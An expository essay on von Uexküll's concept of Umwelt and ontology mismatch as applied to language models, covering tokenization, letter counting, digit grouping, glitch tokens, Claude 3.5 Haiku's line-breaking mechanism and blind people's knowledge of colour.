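# The Perceptual World of a Language Model and the Problem of Ontology Mismatch

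## Umwelt, ontology and the question of mismatch

An Umwelt is the part of the world that a given animal or machine can sense, distinguish and act on. The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the ordinary German word for "environment" this technical sense in his work on animal behaviour. In AI research, an ontology is the set of things, properties and categories a system uses to model the world. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from written text, so their Umwelt differs greatly from a human's. Whether their ontology also differs is a separate question, which matters to anyone who wants to give such a system a goal, ask it what it has found, or interpret its internal workings.

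### The tick and its functional circles

*A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) describes von Uexküll's standard example, the tick. A tick hangs motionless on a branch. When a mammal passes, butyric acid from its skin glands makes the tick let go and drop. The touch of hair then sets the tick crawling until it finds skin, and the skin's warmth makes it bore in and drink. The mammal gives off hundreds of other stimuli, but none of them affects what the tick does. Von Uexküll thought the poverty of the tick's world was useful because relying on so few signals makes its behaviour dependable.

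Everything an animal perceives makes up its *Merkwelt*, or perceptual world, and everything it brings about makes up its *Wirkwelt*, or world of effects. Together they form the Umwelt. In the functional circle (*Funktionskreis*) that joins them, a stimulus leads to an action, the action changes the animal's situation, and the changed situation supplies the next stimulus. The *Umgebung* is the wider surroundings as an observer sees them. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, von Uexküll (1934) wrote that the Umwelt is "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and added that these surroundings are simply the human Umwelt. A zoologist who lists what the tick misses is therefore comparing the tick's world with a human one, because no observer-independent view is available.

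The selection that produces an Umwelt also affects what counts as one thing. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that the single mammal an observer sees need not exist as an object for the tick, which may encounter a smell, a texture and a warmth as three separate things that happen to come in order. The same holds for space. Von Uexküll cites an experiment in which the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber set two compass points a little more than a centimetre apart on a person's neck, and the person felt both. When Weber moved them down the back at the same spacing, they seemed to draw together until the person felt only one, so two places in the surroundings had become one place in the Umwelt.

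Von Uexküll used the term Umwelt in two ways, and most later disagreement about machines goes back to this. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, distinguishes a view from outside, in which a researcher works out which features of the surroundings a species can register and respond to, from a view from inside, in which the Umwelt is an individual creature's own stream of experience. Researchers can establish the first by observation and experiment, but only the creature itself has access to the second, and von Uexküll did not always make clear which he meant. Feiten also records that von Uexküll rejected Darwin's account of evolution and based a totalitarian theory of the state on his own biology. Von Uexküll saw that theory realised in the Nazi party's rise to power, but his account of the tick does not depend on it.

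### A definition in terms of distinctions

The view from outside is well suited to mathematics. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2015) describes a world that can be in various states and an agent whose sensors respond to those states and whose actions change them. Two world states count as the same for the agent if no sequence of actions, however long, would make the probabilities of its sensor readings differ between them. This rule sorts the states into classes, and the agent's Umwelt consists of the distinctions it can draw with those classes.

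A lamp with four possible states illustrates this. The agent has a sensor that registers only light or dark, and a button that can turn the lamp on but not off. The lamp's state doesn't change unless the agent presses the button.

| State of the lamp | Sensor now | Sensor after pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Lit, red casing | light | light |
| Lit, blue casing | light | light |
| Off, red casing, sound bulb | dark | light |
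| Off, red casing, burnt-out bulb | dark | dark |

The sensor alone separates the states into two classes, lit and unlit. Pressing the button splits the unlit class, because a working bulb lights up and a burnt-out one does not. No action separates a red casing from a blue one while the lamp is lit, so the agent cannot tell those two states apart. The agent's world therefore has three states, while the observer's has four. The agent can pick out 2³ = 8 sets of states and the observer 2⁴ = 16, including the empty set and the whole. Such a collection of sets is called a σ-algebra, which means that it contains the complement of each of its members and the unions of its members. For worlds with infinitely many states, Ay and Löhr define the Umwelt directly as a σ-algebra, because a list of classes would carry too little information.

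Sensing matters more than acting in this definition. An agent without the button can still tell light from dark, so a passive observer has an Umwelt if the world it watches is rich enough. But if the agent loses its sensor, it can't tell any of the four states apart, and though its actions may still change a great deal, only someone else can tell what they changed.

The definition also implies that an agent may be unable to tell two different states of the world apart, even with unlimited observations. Ay and Löhr illustrate this with a world of five states and an agent that only watches. From one starting state, the sensor shows 0 or 1 at random. The world then moves, again at random, to a state that always gives 0 or to one that always gives 1, and from there to a state that gives random readings forever. Had the world begun in that last state, the agent would have seen the same thing,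 a run of fair coin tosses. An engineer who knows the mechanism can tell the two beginnings apart, but the agent cannot. Ay and Löhr prove that, under some technical conditions, there is always a simpler imagined world that fits everything the agent could ever observe. A model of the world can therefore fit all the agent's readings and still be wrong about what produces them. Similarly, two states of affairs are the same to a system that receives only text if they would lead to the same text whatever the system wrote in reply.

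Ay and Löhr state that drawing a distinction, in their sense, does not imply conscious experience. They also say that two agents in the same world will usually have Umwelten that overlap but do not coincide. They suggest that a distance between σ-algebras could measure how much the two Umwelten differ, but leave that measure for later work.

### From animals to robots

The AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s mostly worked on symbols that programmers had written. A program might contain an entry for "chair" that described it as something to sit or stand on. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first AI researcher to draw directly on von Uexküll. Brooks objected that such descriptions came from human introspection. A robot on wheels can neither sit on a chair nor climb it. Brooks wrote in 1991 that each "robot species"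 would have its own Merkwelt, or perceptual world, determined by its sensors.

Brooks accordingly built robots with several simple modules instead of a central description of the world. Each module linked some sensors to some motors, much as a functional circle does. One module might drive the robot forward, a second might take over to turn it away from an obstacle, and a third might override both to steer it towards a light. But the designer still decided how each module turned sensor readings into movements. Later researchers let the robots learn that part with artificial neural networks. These consist of many small units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights that are adjusted in training, adds them up and passes on a result.

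Learning in neural networks weakened one of von Uexküll's arguments. He had held that a machine follows rules that people built into it and only people can change, whereas an organism carries its own rule and uses it to grow and repair itself. A network that has adjusted its own weights fits neither description. Its designers did not write the rule it follows and often cannot interpret it, but it does not grow or repair its own body. Ziemke and Sharkey therefore warn that when they write of a robot's perception or experience, they are using convenient shorthand.

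*Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (Emmeche 2001) presents arguments on both sides. The argument in favour is that an Umwelt requires only a circular link between sensors and motors, and even simple robots have such a link, so they have Umwelten just as ticks do. Opponents grant the feedback loop but argue that it amounts to an Umwelt only where there is already a living subject for whom the signals mean something. Defenders of the robot reply that this builds the answer into the definition, by placing the decisive ingredient inside the organism where no test of behaviour can detect it. Emmeche sides with the opponents. He defines the Umwelt as an experienced world, concludes that the notion cannot be reduced to a functional one, and calls robots only partly "situated" in their surroundings.

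The reply gives some reason to reject Emmeche's definition as a research tool, since nobody could use the definition to find out whether a new device has an Umwelt. But it gives no reason to reject the definition as a reading of von Uexküll, who meant a world of experience at least some of the time.

### The dispute over language models

The question came up again, in a harder form, with language models. Brooks's robots had wheels and could move through the physical world, but a language model in its basic form only receives and returns text.

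Enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind, ties mind to the activity by which a living body keeps itself in existence. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) examine language models from this perspective and find that they fail the conditions for being autonomous agents. A language model is not the product of its own activity, and that activity does not directly affect it. It generates no norms or goals of its own, so nothing is at stake for it. It is also only partly the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. Their subject is agency, and concluding that a language model has no Umwelt requires a further premise, the one on Emmeche's negative side, that only a being that is already an active subject can have one. Barandiaran and Almendros do not consider the models mere statistics, however. They call a language model a "library-that-talks" and describe its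 training texts as a kind of textual body.

Others use "Umwelt" functionally, to mean whatever limits what a system can represent. *Kernel Based Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents*, a 2022 paper on agent design, ties an artificial agent's Umwelt to its sensors and effectors. Vallego (2026), in *AI world models, ecolinguistics, and ecosophical prediction*, writes of a "Machine Umwelt" that depends on a system's sensors and on the numerical space into which it compresses their readings. He also calls this space a phenomenology, which implies that the system has experience, but he gives no argument for this. His remarks on language models do not depend on that claim. He notes that people live partly in what the semiotician Morten Tønnessen calls a Conceptual Umwelt, which is reality as structured by language, narrative and ideology. He says a language model takes in this layer without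 the direct sensory experience that underlies it in people.

The philosophers M. Beatrice Fazi and Shane Denson disagree about whether a language model that inherits its material from people in this way shares their world or builds its own. Fazi's *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024) holds that a language model has no access to things outside it but organises its internal representations into a coherent whole, which she calls "a world", though not *the* world. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* replies with Donald Davidson's 1974 argument against the idea that different cultures or sciences might inhabit incommensurable worlds. On this argument, nobody has a neutral standpoint from which to compare two such worlds, and anyone who can recognise something as language can already translate much of it. Denson observes that people notice when a chatbot invents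 a book or a court case only because they take most of its other sentences to be about the same books and courts that they know. The model's sentences are linked to those things indirectly, through the people who wrote its training texts. Their beliefs shape the output in the aggregate, even though no single belief passes into a single sentence.

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi replied that the error exists only for the reader. The machine produces a probable continuation whether it invents a book or names a real one. People and models share tokens, the units of text that pass between them, but in her view they share no ontology. She ends with three worlds: the machine's, the human one, and a shared one that people and models have yet to construct.

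Denson and Fazi are partly talking about different things. Denson's argument concerns the sentences a model produces, while Fazi's concerns the numerical processing underneath, and Denson grants that no translation exists between the two. But Fazi's premises don't establish her conclusion, because two systems with quite different origins and no common experience may still draw the same distinctions. Whether they do has to be measured. Davidson's argument, even if it succeeds, doesn't rule out local failures of translation against a background of general agreement. Fazi notes that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn came to treat incommensurability as local in this sense, limited to particular groups of terms that two theories sort differently. Research on AI systems can look for local failures of this kind.

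From here on, "Umwelt" has its functional sense, the part of the world that a system can sense, distinguish and act on. A language model has an Umwelt in this sense. During training, the model resembles the passive observer, with text as its readings. In use, its output becomes part of its next input, and a model that runs a computer command and then reads the result has something like a functional circle. This does not settle whether a language model experiences anything.

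### How a language model works

Before text reaches the model, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for every entry in the vocabulary. It looks up the vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions, so the vector for "bank" can change according to whether "river" or "loan" came before it. A small neural network then transforms each position's vector further. An activation is the vector that the model has computed for a given position at a given layer.

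At the last layer the model turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities by the formula

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Barandiaran and Almendros give the prompt "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT continued with "chess". Suppose the vocabulary held only "chess", "cards" and "football", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program then picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process starts again. The continuation probably has less to do with elephants than with a well-known paper by Brooks from 1990, whose title is *Elephants Don't Play Chess*.

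The model's weights begin as random numbers. In the main phase of training, the model receives an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the example, the penalty is about 0.41 if that token was "chess" and 2.41 if it was "football". An automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Later phases train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Many models also take in other kinds of input, such as images or sound, which another component converts into vectors of the same sort.

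The model can therefore learn from text alone only which tokens occur near which others. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, calls this "co-text". Full context also includes the situation in which somebody speaks, which often lets a listener tell whether "This is a very insightful paper" is praise or sarcasm. Durt concludes that language models do not understand meaning, but he allows that co-text makes up for missing context remarkably well, because its patterns come from people who were using language in real situations.

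Training may leave features and latent variables inside the network. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in its activations. If one direction corresponds to "this text is in French", then the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as French. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. For example, a doctor might posit an infection to explain a rash and a high temperature. Similarly, a system that predicts text can do better if it keeps track of who is probably writing, in what mood and for what purpose, even though no token gives this information directly.

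### Ontology mismatch

An Umwelt limits an ontology but does not determine it. Two agents with the same sensor and the same button can sort the lamp's states differently. One may divide them into light and dark, while the other divides them into working and broken and so groups an unlit lamp that has a good bulb with the lit ones. Each can draw the other's distinction from the readings, but neither has to have it as a concept. Agents with different senses may also share a concept. For example, one person reads a thermometer and another puts a hand in the water, and both arrive at the concept of temperature.

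Ontology mismatch occurs when a concept in one system's ontology has no simple counterpart in another's. The distinction may lie outside the second system's Umwelt, as the casing's colour does for the agent while the lamp is lit. More sensors or other data might then fix the mismatch. Alternatively, the second system may be able to draw the distinction but spread it over several of its own concepts or merge it into a larger one. The tick, for example, divides what people call a mammal into smell, texture and warmth. Vallego suggests that a machine with chemical sensors might treat a fungus and the tree root it lives on as one object, because their signals always occur together, though he reports no such machine. In these cases extra sensors may not help, and anyone who wants to refer to the mammal, or to the root alone, has to find out how the other system's concepts combine to pick it out.

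Ontology mismatch raises two questions about language models. The first is whether, and where, a model's concepts differ from people's. The answer depends on what information about the world reaches the model through its tokens, modalities and training data, and on whether the structure of the world pushes different learners towards the same categories. The Umwelt representation hypothesis, named after von Uexküll's term, is one proposal about whether learners converge in this way. The second question is what follows if the concepts do differ. People use human concepts when they give a model a goal, ask it a question or try to interpret its activations, and they need those concepts to correspond to something in the model.

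## Tokens: the form in which text reaches a model

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines which differences between texts reach a language model directly and which the model has to work out. It plays roughly the role that skin and smell play for the tick. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) describes tokens as the bridge from the world people share to the model's internal world.

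Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published the method in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) credits its use for language to a 2016 paper by Sennrich and colleagues.

### Byte-pair encoding step by step

BPE builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters as tokens, counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs, and joins the most common pair into a new token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers have chosen. In practice, tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they can handle any script.

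Suppose the sample contains "berry" five times, "her" twice, "straw" three times and "raw" once. At the start, the most common pair is "e" followed by "r", which occurs seven times. In this example, ties go to the pair that appears first in the sample.

| Step | Pair joined | Count | berry | her | straw | raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | b e r r y | h e r | s t r a w | r a w |
| 1 | e + r | 7 | b er r y | h er | s t r a w | r a w |
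| 2 | b + er | 5 | ber r y | h er | s t r a w | r a w |
| 3 | ber + r | 5 | berr y | h er | s t r a w | r a w |
| 4 | berr + y | 5 | berry | h er | s t r a w | r a w |
| 5 | r + a | 4 | berry | h er | s t ra w | ra w |
| 6 | ra + w | 4 | berry | h er | s t raw | raw |
| 7 | s + t | 3 | berry | h er | st raw | raw |
| 8 | st + raw | 3 | berry | h er | straw | raw |

The vocabulary now has 17 entries, nine letters and eight merged tokens. If the tokenizer numbers them in the order they appeared, "berry" is 13 and "straw" is 17. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "strawberry" becomes "straw" and "berry", so the model receives 17 and 13. The word "berth" becomes "ber", "t" and "h", or 11, 7 and 5. Different samples and vocabulary sizes produce different splits. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism"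 takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

Tokenizing text this way keeps common words whole, each with its own vector, and shortens the list, so it takes less computation to process. But the numbers 17 and 13 don't show that the word has ten letters, that three of them are r's, or that token 13 begins with the same letters as token 11. The list also doesn't show how far across the page a word is, or which digits of two numbers belong in the same column.

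BPE discards nothing, since anyone with the vocabulary list can turn the numbers back into text. The misspelling "strawbery" becomes 17, 11 and 4, while "strawberry" becomes 17 and 13. Because a change of spelling changes the readings, spelling is inside the model's Umwelt by Ay and Löhr's definition. But the model never receives the list, so it has to infer from other text what each token contains. Zimmerman and colleagues point out, however, that a text-only model cannot perceive the shape of a letter such as "c", though a verbal description may be enough for some purposes.

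### Counting letters

Models that receive words in this form should have trouble counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly divided among one, two and three, and the models had to answer with the next token. They scored close to 33%, the rate for random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word was.

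Counting all the letters in a word is easier, but it also depends on the tokenizer. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on this task. Accuracy was 97.7% for English words that formed a single token and 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, which may explain part of the fall, so Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. Across all the study's tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the English words should have been easier.

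Leading models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry", once a well-known failure. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on small variants, including misspelled and invented words. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s …’ test* (2026) reports a test from April 2026 in which GPT-5.5 counted two r's in "cranberry", which has three. These isolated examples, some from testers looking for failures, show that the weakness persisted into 2026 but not how common it was. A model can often avoid the error by writing the word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter a token.

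### Arithmetic and the grouping of digits

Ordinary BPE treats numbers like words, so a number's frequency in the sample decides how the tokenizer cuts it. GPT-3's tokenizer had a token for 710 but none for 711. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI switched to a fixed rule that cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) showed that the direction matters. People group digits from the right, so that the units of one number line up with the units of another.

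| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

If digits are grouped from the left and two seven-digit numbers have an eight-digit sum, the first token of each number covers the millions down to the ten-thousands, while the first token of the sum starts at the tens of millions. Singh and Strouse forced grouping from the right by writing the numbers with commas. Accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

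Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that commas did not help merely because people usually write large numbers with them. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping brought no such gain, so the improvement probably did not come from extra tokens giving the model more room to compute. When the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time, and in nearly every wrong answer the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The model recovered almost all the lost accuracy if it first copied out the problem with commas.

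Developers still have not settled on one rule. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model that groups digits from the right and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives each digit its own token. In September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured how Claude's token count grew as a number got longer. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and so on, as it would if the tokenizer grouped digits in threes from the left. A grouping that changes as the number grows could produce the same counts.

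It is less clear how much tokenization still reduces accuracy on number tasks. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested leading models on elementary number tasks, requiring exact answers. On numbers longer than the usual range, GPT-5.4 scored 40.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0%, and Gemini 3 scored 63.4% with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with extended reasoning. Ni attributes some of the differences between models to their tokenizers, but the models also differ in training and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect.

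Experiments that vary only the tokenizer give firmer evidence. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small models to add three-digit numbers, with either one token per digit or one per number, and varied this separately for the question and the answer. Most of the effect came from how the answer was tokenized. Tokens are also the units of a model's actions, and they determine what training rewards it for producing.

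The choice of tokenizer can even determine which features a model forms. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenizers on the addition of six-digit numbers. The model developed features for a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 when each number was split into two tokens, but developed none of these features when most numbers were a single token. The arithmetic was the same in both cases, so the difference in the model's ontology came from how the numbers were tokenized.

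### Glitch tokens and uneven languages

Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first but rare in the second gets its own token, but training hardly adjusts that token's vector. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses the term "glitch token" for such tokens when they are nearly or entirely absent from training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a simple test in which the model must repeat a token and write nothing else. The DeepSeek models responded to the token " Nameeee", with a space in front, as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression.

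The problem persists in newer models but affects only a small part of the vocabulary. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examined the token vectors of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. About 936 out of roughly 200,000 were unusually short, probably because those tokens never occurred in training. Nearly all of them were reserved tokens or stray bytes, which users would rarely type. The post also discusses a glitch token in GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text differently, without changing the model's weights.

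Tokenizers also treat languages unevenly, which affects many more people. BPE makes most of its merges in the languages that dominate its sample, so words in other languages stay in small pieces. One measure of this is fertility, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. *The African Language Tax* (2026) uses these counts to compare how leading models' tokenizers handle African languages. If one language has a fertility of 1.5 and another of 3, a text with the same number of words needs twice as many tokens in the second, and half as much text fits into the model's input.

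Accuracy can also fall. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer answered basic arithmetic questions as well in Italian as in English, but its performance fell by 53% in Farsi. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) kept the questions in English and changed only the digits, writing 336 calculations in 20 other numeral scripts. On average, accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87% across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. The models could still usually name the script and convert its digits into the familiar ones.

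Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from tokens. In their statistical model, which left out Gemini, each additional token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.82. Writing the digits in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, multiplied the odds by about 0.14 after controlling for the number of tokens. Splitting digits into more tokens therefore does some harm, but much of the loss seems to come from how rarely a script appears in training. Listing the digits of both scripts side by side in the prompt helped more than any other change.

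### How models recover spelling

A model can learn which characters its tokens contain because the same word can be split into tokens in different ways. In the toy vocabulary, "berry" is one token and the misspelling "bery" is two, "ber" and "y". Both occur in sentences about fruit, so a model that links them predicts the surrounding text better. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute a similar explanation to Kaushal and Mahowald, who also found that certain characters are associated with certain parts of speech. English words that end in "ly", for instance, are often adverbs.

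Datta and colleagues looked for such knowledge inside the models that had failed to count letters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations, and tested each probe on words that were not in its training data. Probes on the early and middle layers could recover how many times a letter occurred in a word. They then copied activations from one prompt into another to see which parts of the network affected the answer. Some components in the last layers lowered the score of the correct count. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain why these models miscounted.

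Interpretability researchers often describe a model's early layers as "detokenizing", or putting words back together from their pieces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* indirectly supports this description. It translated the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into words the model was disposed to produce. The results were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and coherent concepts appeared only later. This pattern would be expected if early layers were still assembling the input, although the translation method may just work less well there.

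### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A person can see when the next word won't fit. A language model receives tokens without character counts or a view of the page, but it has to predict the line breaks to predict these texts well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

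One study removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width. In the study's main example, the width is 50 characters and the last line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

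Each token's vector encodes the token's length in characters. Several attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side within a layer, use these lengths to estimate the number of characters in the line so far. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five heads in the first layer produce an estimate with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit to the true count, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

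**Representing the count.** Haiku represents 150 character counts as points along a curve that twists through space somewhat like a helix. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average activations for these counts. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the model distinguishes lengths less precisely in long lines than in short ones. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that respond when the mouse is in a particular place.

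To check that Haiku uses this curve, they deleted the six dimensions from the activations in one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Replacing the activations with those for a different count also changed whether Haiku broke the line in the main example.

The model detects that a line is nearly full by comparing the current character count with the widths of earlier lines. It stores those widths at the line-break tokens, on a curve similar to the one for the count. Other attention heads, called boundary heads in the study, rotate one curve relative to the other. Each head attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the line width. A single head can respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets distinguishes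 the two.

**Deciding whether the word fits.** Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the predicted word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The researchers then used the mechanism to create an equivalent of a visual illusion. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to computer code, where it can be useful to count from the marker instead of the line break. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the main example without changing the length of the line. The heads shifted part of their attention to the marker, as they might in a file of code changes, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted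 the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption mostly came from code or served as separators.

Results from other models and tasks are mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked in three open models for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found them where the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens, but not where it had to combine information from many positions or extract it from meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task and found that a model's size alone did not determine how well it did.

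Haiku is good at breaking lines, yet models have trouble counting r's, although both tasks depend on character counts that the tokenizer hides. The difference probably comes from training. Fixed-width text is common, and tracking line length helps the model predict its line breaks, whereas few documents state how many times a letter occurs in a word.

### Order and time

Attention compares a vector from the current position, called the query, with vectors from earlier positions, called keys. The comparison itself takes no account of where the tokens stand, so most models add a position encoding. Many use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For one pair of dimensions, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

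score = |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two vectors, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per token. Only the distance m − n matters, so moving both tokens a hundred places along changes nothing. A different method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Ni reports that RoPE works less well at distances the model did not meet in training, and argues that ALiBi's preference for nearby tokens hinders the addition of long numbers, where a carried digit can affect distant ones.

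These methods measure distance in tokens. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, is also measured in tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* warns that comparing the windows of different models is misleading because the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text.

Elapsed time does not appear in the token list. If a person gives a chatbot the same answer after a minute or after a year, the model receives identical tokens and computes identical probabilities, unless the surrounding software adds the date or time. The wording may offer clues, such as a "good morning" that follows a "good night", but without them the model cannot distinguish the two cases by observation alone. A model that can run a command to check the time can bring elapsed time into its Umwelt by acting, just as the agent with the lamp discovered the burnt-out bulb by pressing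 the button.

### Reading bytes and images of text

Some models read characters or bytes instead of using BPE. They receive "strawberry" as ten units, with each r separate. Larni and colleagues report that two such models, ByT5 and CANINE, are more robust on tasks that involve characters, which supports the view that tokenizers cause some of the failures. But a model that receives every letter still has to learn to count them, and the results of Datta and colleagues suggest that a model can count correctly internally and still give a wrong answer.

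The main drawback of replacing tokens with characters or bytes is longer input. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so ten letters require 45 comparisons where two tokens require one. At the 3.2 characters per token that Larni and colleagues measured for English words, reading single characters would require about ten times as many comparisons. The MEGABYTE model reduces the number of comparisons by grouping bytes into patches. Singh and Strouse expect such schemes to introduce biases of their own. With bytes, input length also still depends on the language, because the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Devanagari character.

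Researchers have also built models that read text rendered as an image and split into small square patches. This preserves the shapes of letters and the layout of the page, so a model could compare the lengths of two lines without counting characters. The patches still divide the text, however, and their edges can cut through a letter.

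## Learning about colour, sound and space from text and images

A language model trained only on text has never seen a colour or heard a sound, but it learns from text written by people who have. People blind from birth are in a partly similar position with colour. They cannot perceive it through another sense, so they learn about it mainly from what others say. Unlike a language model, they have bodies and other senses.

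### What blind people know about colour

Recent research mostly contradicts the philosopher John Locke's view that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Locke thought a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but take "yellow" to be a texture. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes a study in which people born blind understood, much as sighted people did, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt, who covered the same study for the British Psychological Society, reports that the blind participants could also reason about the colours of new objects from the objects' category alone.

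Blind people know less about the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted adults to sort 30 animals, named on cards, by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only at 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put the pig with the flamingo and the polar bear with the swan, but blind participants formed no such groups.

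If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted participants described colour more consistently than shape or texture. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Blind participants gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds, for example. Kind is a poor guide to colour, since polar bears are white and grizzly bears are brown. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that sighted people's language doesn't help anyone learn typical animal colours. Both explanations may be right, since people can find an animal's colour easy to name but seldom mention it because most listeners already know it.

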